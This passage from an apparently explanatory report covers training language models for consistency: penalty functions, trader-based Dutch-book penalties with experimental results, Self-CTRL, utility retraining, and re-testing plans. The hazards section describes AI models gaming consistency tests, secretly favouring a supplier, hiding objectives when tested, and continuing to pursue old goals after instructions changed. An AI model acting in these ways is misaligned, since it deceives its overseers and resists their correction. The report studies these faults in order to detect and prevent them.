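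### Penalizing contradictions without an answer key

Consistency training usually compares a prompt with a variant of itself. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, extend the idea to any relation that a set of answers should satisfy. Developers write a function φ that gives 0 to a consistent set of answers and −1 to an inconsistent one. They then train the model to maximize

ordinary training objective + λ × average φ

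where λ sets how much consistency counts. For the assistant's three plans, φ could be −1 whenever its three answers form a circle. If it makes each circular choice 80% of the time, its answers form a circle with probability 0.8³ + 0.2³, or 0.52, so the average φ is −0.52.

The ordinary objective has to stay in the formula because a model can avoid the penalty in useless ways. Pres and colleagues describe a model so cautious that it never says anything it could contradict. A model that always chose the option with the longest description would also avoid circular preferences.

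Andrews proposes basing the penalties on representation theorems, which show that choices meet certain conditions if and only if some objective could explain them. Developers would generate choice problems, collect the model's answers and penalize it based on the size of any violation of these conditions. The penalty would be the profit from the best Dutch book for probabilities and 1 minus the efficiency index for budgets. Developers could calculate both without knowing the right answers.

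The theorems also guarantee that if the penalty is zero, no other test of the same answers can show a violation of the same standard. To test more answers, Andrews suggests having a second model search for problems that expose contradictions, and including several wordings of each problem.

Andrews reports no training experiments. Aguiar and Kashaev (2026) object in *GARP-EFM* that such a penalty could affect training in unexpected ways and that someone has to choose its weight. They also cite evidence that the efficiency index depends heavily on the design of the test, which makes it a poor target.

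### Learning from consistent choices

Aguiar and Kashaev instead trained a model on examples of consistent choices. They simulated 50,000 shoppers who each made 50 purchases of three goods. They drew each purchase at random from those that used up the budget, and kept it only if it didn't violate GARP given the shopper's earlier purchases. By Afriat's theorem, each shopper therefore has a utility function that explains all their purchases. They then fine-tuned Chronos-2, Amazon's model for forecasting numerical series, on these records.

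The test data came from 154 real people who had each made 50 choices in an earlier experiment. After seeing a person's first 35 choices, the fine-tuned model predicted the next one with 31% less error than the original model. Over the next 5, 10 or 15 choices, its error was 17% to 18% lower. Only 20 of the people satisfied GARP, so training on perfectly consistent shoppers helped the model predict people whose choices were not perfectly consistent.

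The study doesn't show that GARP itself caused the gain. The simulated shoppers also spent their whole budget at the stated prices, a pattern Chronos-2 may not have learned before. A comparison with shoppers who spend their whole budget but violate GARP would separate the two explanations.

Chronos-2 also only predicts what other people buy. To test whether such training makes a language model's own choices more consistent, developers would have to fine-tune an agent on similar purchase records and then have it spend budgets, preferably on goods that weren't in the records.

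### Training against a trader

Dutch books can also serve as a training signal. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) first shows why more data may not remove some contradictions. Suppose half the training texts assert a claim, half deny it, and the two sides tend to write in different styles. If 80% of the texts in one style assert it and 80% of those in the other deny it, a perfect text predictor gives the claim a probability of 0.8 in the first style and 0.2 in the second.

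A language model can give the same claim a probability of 20% when prompted in one style and 80% in another. If the model bets at those odds, a trader can buy a $1 bet on the claim from it for $0.20 in the first style, sell it back for $0.80 in the second, and keep $0.60 whether or not the claim is true. Yet each probability correctly predicts what people writing in that style would say. Training on text prediction never compares the two probabilities, so it doesn't push them to agree.

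Dragonevskiy therefore added a penalty equal to the trader's best profit from two simple kinds of Dutch book. In the first, the trader bets on a statement and its negation and earns |p + q − 1|/2 per unit staked, where p and q are the model's probabilities for the two. If the model gives them 0.7 and 0.5, the profit is 0.1. In the second, the trader bets on the same statement in two question formats and earns half the difference between the two probabilities.

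In the first experiment, the penalty nearly eliminated contradictions about negation in Qwen2.5 1.5B, but half the runs went wrong. Some models gave everything a probability near 0.5. Others gave extreme probabilities that agreed with each other but had little to do with the truth. Dragonevskiy then added a term that rewarded accurate probabilities for known facts:

| | Original model | Trained on facts only | Penalty and accuracy term added |
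|---|---|---|---|
| Profit from negations (median) | 0.237 | 0.282 | 0.0015 |
| Profit from two formats (average) | 0.097 | 0.116 | 0.041 |
| Profit from chains of comparisons, not penalized in training (average) | 0.0036 | 0.020 | 0.0015 |
| Accuracy on new facts | 55.3% | 83.2% | 84.8% |

Eight of the ten runs with both the accuracy term and the penalty passed the stability check. In a later comparison, the accuracy term alone reduced contradictions about negation by a factor of 2.4 but had no effect on contradictions between formats. The penalty was therefore responsible for the drop in contradictions between formats.

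Dragonevskiy predicted that training on contradictions between two statements would carry over to new examples of the same kind, but not to contradictions among three. The prediction was only partly right. In the first experiment, probabilities for "both A and B" didn't improve beyond noise. But the model became more consistent about chains such as "A is larger than B, B is larger than C, so A is larger than C", and this happened in all ten runs of the second experiment. The model had seen the comparison words in training but not the chains, which suggests the benefit depends more on familiar vocabulary than on the logical pattern.

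Some of the improvement depended on the wording used in training. Phi-3.5 was almost perfectly consistent when negation was phrased as it had been in training. With a new phrase, the profit was 0.005, still far below the 0.126 for a model trained without the penalty. Results were also less stable in a larger model with 7 billion parameters, where one of four runs collapsed. A small follow-up found settings that avoided this.

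Another problem with using the trader's profit as a training target is that a low profit can come from overconfidence. Before training, the larger model had almost no contradictions within a single format, but it was nearly certain about almost everything. The experiments also trained only probabilities, not preferences. A similar trader could penalize circular preferences by offering swaps instead of bets, but that would need its own test.

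### Matching words, actions and character

When an agent's stated values don't match its actions, developers can change either one. Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Self-CTRL*, had a language model describe how it handles a type of request and, separately, answer such requests. The same model, acting as a group of judges, scored how well the answers fitted the description. Reinforcement learning then adjusted the description, the answers or both.

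Training the descriptions made them much more useful for predicting what the model would do. Another model that read them predicted refusals correctly 92% of the time, up from 36%. Training the answers reduced failures on a test of harmful requests from 15.0% to 0.5% without substantially increasing refusals of harmless ones.

Whether to train the model's descriptions or its actions depends on which is right. If the server-repair agent skips backups in 18% of its repairs, training its descriptions would teach it to admit this, while training its actions would teach it to make the backups. Training its actions to fit a bad rule would make the agent worse. When the model is used as a judge, it may also miss the same problems it misses when answering.

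If shifting personas cause the contradictions, developers can train the model to have a single character, but this may have side effects. Jhaveri and colleagues trained Gemma 3 27B towards a joyful persona. It broke rules less often and showed less frustration when they rejected its answers, but it caught only 24.5% of planted errors, down from 40.5%.

### Retraining a model's utilities

Removing contradictions doesn't settle what a model should prefer. Mazeika and colleagues tried to change a model's preferences directly by retraining its utilities towards those of a simulated citizens' assembly. A language model played citizens with profiles based on US census data, who discussed and voted on outcomes. The team then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to make its forced choices match the assembly's votes.

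The retrained model agreed with the assembly more often on comparisons it hadn't seen, and its political bias fell. This shows that training can move a model's measured utilities towards a chosen target. But the team tested the model on the same kind of forced choices they used in training, so the results don't establish how it would act as an agent. The assembly's simulated citizens may also differ from real ones.

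An assembly's votes can form a circle, as the company board's did, and a model that copied each vote exactly would have the same circle. Developers should therefore check the target for circles before training. If they find one, they have to decide how to break it or accept that the model will not rank the options in it.

### The hazards of enforcing consistency

A model can learn to pass a test without becoming more consistent in its work. If developers train it on value ladders, it may learn to pick the description with stronger adjectives. Phi-3.5 showed a mild form of this when it did better on familiar wording. Anyone who tested it on its training questions would have found almost no contradictions.

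Training can also remove differences that people want to keep. A model that tosses a coin to choose between each pair of three options will produce circular preferences a quarter of the time, so penalizing circular preferences trains it to make up a ranking. That would be a mistake if the model has no preference because the options are too different to compare, or because its users reasonably disagree. Pres, Li and colleagues do not argue for perfect consistency, and they consider it an open question when consistency becomes harmfully rigid.

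A narrower penalty would leave room for this. Let S be the sum of the rates at which a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Any fixed mixture of rankings gives a sum between 1 and 2, so developers could use

penalty = the largest of 0, S − 2 and 1 − S

The penalty is then zero for a model that chooses by coin toss and for one that reproduces the choices of Condorcet's raters. It is 0.4 for the assistant that makes each circular choice 80% of the time.

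The most serious hazard, which Grace raised, is that a more consistent agent would pursue a bad objective more forcefully. An agent that secretly favours one supplier in only some purchases does less damage than one that favours it every time. Africa and Mani's results on sycophancy show that training for consistency can strengthen a fault in this way.

A consistent fault is easier to find and correct than an occasional one. If a purchasing agent wrongly favours one supplier in 5% of purchases, a tester who examines 20 of them has a 64% chance of seeing it at least once. If the agent does so every time, the tester will see it in the first purchase. Pres, Li and colleagues similarly argue that consistent models would be more predictable and easier to audit, and the improved predictions of refusals in *Self-CTRL* support this.

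The reply is more convincing about finding faults than about correcting them. In the simulated investment fund, two models that had kept to their original goal continued to pursue it after the instructions changed. Testers can also miss a consistent objective if it affects only situations they didn't think to test, or if the model hides it when it suspects a test. Developers should therefore check what a model prefers before making it more consistent, and confirm afterwards that they can still redirect it.

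### Re-testing a repaired model

Testers should test a repaired model on questions that weren't used to repair it. They should compare its results with those of the original model and of a copy that had the same amount of ordinary training. Both comparisons matter because ordinary training on facts made the model in Dragonevskiy's experiment less consistent about chains of comparisons. Comparing the repaired model only with that copy would have made it look better than it was.

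For a purchasing agent, the re-test could look like this:

| What changes | Test | Result that counts against the repair |
|---|---|---|
| Options | Suppliers and products that appeared in no training question | Contradictions fall only for familiar ones |
| Context | The same choices in a new format or language, or after an unrelated conversation | The agent pays a different price to avoid the same delay |
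| Task length | 10, 100 and 1,000 purchases, some of them taken over from another agent | Later purchases contradict earlier ones |
| Instructions | A new budget or priority halfway through | The agent keeps following the old one |
| Objective | Purchases where the user's wishes are known | The agent makes the same wrong choice more often |
| Other behaviour | Flattery, harmful requests and harmless requests that look harmful | Any of these gets worse |

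Testers should set the pass marks in advance and make the test large enough to support them. If none of 300 independent triples is circular, they can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 1%. The triples must not share pairs, or one unusual answer could affect many of them. If the model fails and developers retrain it on the questions it got wrong, the next test needs new questions.
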